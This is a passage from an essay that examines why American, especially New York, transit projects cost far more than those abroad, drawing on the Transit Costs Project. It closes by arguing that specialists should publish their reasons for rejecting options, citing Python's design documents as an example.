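Many people blame unions, and they are partly right. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that an accountant had found about 900 workers on the payroll of another New York rail project that had only about 700 jobs. The Transit Costs Project also found too many workers, and put labour at 40% to 60% of construction costs in the north-eastern United States. In Sweden, where wages are high and most workers belong to a union, the share was 23%.

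These figures also show why labour can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a New York project costs 100, of which 50 is labour. If labour fell to Sweden's share and everything else still cost 50, the total would be

50 / (1 − 0.23) ≈ 65.

That would save about a third, which is a lot of money but far less than the gap with cheaper cities. The project attributed at most a quarter of the difference in labour costs to higher pay, and most of it to using more people, including managers and consultants as well as construction workers. Cutting wages would therefore address the smaller part of the problem.

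Other popular explanations for New York's high construction costs are weaker. Rome and Istanbul are also old and crowded, and they build for less despite having ancient ruins underground and, in Istanbul's case, a need to withstand earthquakes. Corruption is probably not the main cause either, since Italy has had serious corruption and still builds for much less. Italian costs did fall after the investigations and reforms of the 1990s, which suggests that corruption can raise costs.

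The comparison also helps check Luu's claims. He complains that people at parties never mention the ground, which civil engineers tell him is a major cause of delay. The engineers may be right about why a particular project runs late, but other countries have difficult ground too, so it does not explain why American projects cost so much more. Luu also suggests that North American builders spend too much on reducing risk. That may be true of some tests and surveys, but Sweden builds cheaply and is not known for building collapses.

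#### What the project found

The project focused heavily on the stations. On Second Avenue, builders dug out spaces up to about twice as long as the platforms, whereas in the foreign cases the spaces were usually no more than a fifth longer than the platforms. Much of the extra space went to equipment and staff rooms, partly because departments wanted their own rooms. Workers also mined two of the three new stations as caverns beneath the street, which costs more than digging down from the surface.

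It also criticised how agencies buy construction. The agencies had too few experienced employees, so they relied on consultants and struggled to control them. Contracts pushed risks onto builders, who charged more to cover them, and few firms bid. Utilities and other public bodies could demand expensive extras in return for cooperating.

A critic who blamed engineers' ignorance for all three options that Americans left unused would be wrong about two of them. Planners knew they could dig stations from the surface, but in some places they chose not to, to spare the street above. Agencies often did overlook foreign practice, because their managers had little contact with it. Hiring more in-house engineers was partly outside the agencies' control, since politicians can limit their payrolls or salaries.

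Alon Levy stood to gain attention from a dramatic finding, and a university project set up to explain high costs has some interest in showing that costs are high. The comparison is easier to believe because the project published its cost data with sources, so an engineer or an agency could look for mistakes.

Testing the remedies is harder than the first test, which needed only public records of what projects had cost. In 2015, Massachusetts halted a light-rail extension in Boston when its estimated cost reached about $3 billion. Officials simplified the stations, strengthened the agency's management team and cut the budget to about $2.3 billion. This suggests that design and management matter, but the agency made several changes at once, and some of the savings came from building less. The line still cost about $300 million per kilometre, though it runs mostly above ground. Many foreign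 cities pay less than that for a subway.

The size of the gap is therefore much better established than how much each cause contributes to it. The project studied only a few cities in depth, and nobody can assign construction methods to cities at random. People at parties who said that American transit costs too much were right, but many of their explanations would have led to the wrong remedy. Alon Levy's success is weak evidence about casual outsiders, since it took more than a decade of work, much of it with specialists.

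### Publishing the reasons against an option

Outsiders could check objections much more easily if specialists recorded why they had rejected the obvious options. Developers of the programming language Python, for example, already do this in the public documents where they discuss major changes. The standard format includes a section for rejected ideas and the reasons against them, partly to stop people from proposing the same ideas again. Later programmers also don't have to guess which designs their predecessors considered.

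If experts write down why they rejected an idea, others can also see when the reason no longer applies. In 2007 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, rejected a proposal for a "switch" statement, a way of choosing between several cases, because a quick poll at a conference had shown little support. Readers could see that the obstacle was a lack of interest, not a technical flaw. In 2021 Python adopted a more general feature that does much the same job.

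The chatbot experiments suggest that such explanations should address people's actual reasons. An agency could organise a page around the objections it hears most often, and state beside each one what it considered, what evidence it used and what would change its mind. The sign at a building site in Richmond could explain what the sand is for and when it will be removed.

Explaining their reasons and admitting weaknesses takes specialists time, and hostile readers may quote an admitted weakness out of context. Specialists can't answer every objection individually when most are unsound, but they can answer the common ones once. The greater risk for them is that someone will find a mistake in their reasons, though this benefits the public. Researchers could trace the five-micron error because official guidance had cited its sources.
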